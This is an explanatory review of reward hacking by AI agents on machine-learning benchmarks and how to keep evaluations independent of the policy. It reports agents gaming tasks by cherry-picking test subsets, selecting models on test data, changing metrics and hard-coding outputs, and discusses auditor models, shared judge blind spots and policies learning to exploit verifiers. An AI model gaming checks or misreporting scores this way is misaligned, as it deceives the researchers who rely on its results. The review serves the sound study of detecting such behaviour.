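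The 54.0% is better evidence of misconduct than the headline figure. Without the extra instruction, the agents were told to maximize the public score, and looking up an entity's results in the training data did not break the rule against using the test answers. The stated objective favored the shortcut, as it did with the hospital records in *LeakBench*. Once the agents were told that overlapping entities and duplicates were problems, using them was a clear violation.

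Runs that the judges labeled as hacks did much worse on hidden data. In the two tasks that require predicting a number, the median increase in error was 1.005 for these runs and 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores before deciding, which weakens the gap as evidence that their labels are correct. Prasad and colleagues rightly treat it as a check on consistency rather than as independent validation.

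### What makes an evaluation independent

An independent evaluation measures quality but doesn't contribute to the proxy reward, and the policy has no access to it or influence over it. It must be separate in four respects, each of which still leaves some room for error.

| What is separate | What this requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The test cases play no part in training or in choosing the final version | They contain the same leak as the training data |
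| Code | The evaluator uses its own scoring program | Both programs apply the same wrong definition |
| Judge | A different model or a person gives the verdict | Both judges accept the same kind of mistake |
| Access | The policy cannot read, change or query the evaluation | The policy already knows the answers from earlier training |

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why evaluation must be kept separate from the agents being evaluated. In a pilot, agents tried to improve published machine-learning models for science, working in the original code repositories and reporting their own scores. Severe gaming occurred in 5 of 12 tasks. Agents reported results on a favorable part of the test set, used test data to choose a model, changed the metric or hard-coded outputs.

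People first reproduced each published result and fixed the data splits and scoring scripts, and two reviewers checked every task. The researchers then divided the work among three agents. The first improves the model using only training and validation data. The second runs the submitted model on a test set that the first cannot access, much as GRACE-DS does with its hidden test. The third reads the record of the work and looks for misconduct.

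Under this arrangement, the auditor flagged none of the runs on 20 benchmarks. This could mean that the agents behaved well or that the auditor missed cheating, so Zhong and colleagues tested the auditor too. Because the default auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the agents under evaluation, they had three different agents re-audit half of the runs, and the verdicts agreed. Auditors from all three model families flagged every known case of cheating in the pilot, and human reviewers agreed with their verdicts on a sample of clean runs.

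This is good evidence that the auditors can recognize flagrant gaming, but weaker evidence about subtle faults, because the known cases came from a pilot in which the gaming was severe. The benchmarks are also public, so a model may have seen some of the test data before the experiment, and locking the test set away during the run would not undo that.

Researchers can weaken the separation as well. Zhong and colleagues studied how the agents worked on these benchmarks, then wrote extra instructions to help the agents generate ideas and manage experiments. With these instructions, Claude Opus's average improvement over the published results rose from 10.4% to 20.1% on the same 20 benchmarks. Some of that gain may come from fitting the instructions to these benchmarks, so new benchmarks would be a better test.

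Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of faulty runs. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of faulty runs get past both. If they miss the same faults, as many as 10% may get past both, and adding a third judge that also misses those faults would not lower that rate.

High agreement between judges is hard to interpret. Prasad and colleagues had their runs judged again by GLM-5.2, which comes from a different model family than any of their agents. It classed 59.5% of the runs as hacks and agreed with the original judges on 96.4% and 93.5% of runs. The results are therefore unlikely to be explained by judges favoring their own model family. But all the judges worked from the same evidence, so they could share any mistake in how the researchers define a hack.

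Disagreement between evaluators can be more informative than agreement. In Rajan's audit of training data, a second model reviewed the 169 suspicious patches without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first had called wrong and called 32 others wrong. The share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both reviewers must object and 10.5% if one objection is enough. Both reviewers were Claude models and no person labeled the cases, so the true figure could lie outside that range.

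An evaluation also loses its independence if its verdicts become part of the reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proposes sending some of the rollouts that pass a weak check to a stronger verifier and correcting the reward of any exploit it catches. Suppose two of four rollouts pass the weak check by exploiting it and earn 1, while the other two fail and earn 0. GRPO gives the exploits an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. If the audit catches both exploits and lowers their reward to 0, all four advantages become zero, so training does nothing to discourage the exploit. If it lowers their reward to −1, the signs reverse and training makes the exploit less likely.

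This may well be a good use of an expensive verifier. But the policy can then learn to exploit that verifier's mistakes too, so measuring the result requires an evaluator that was not used in training.
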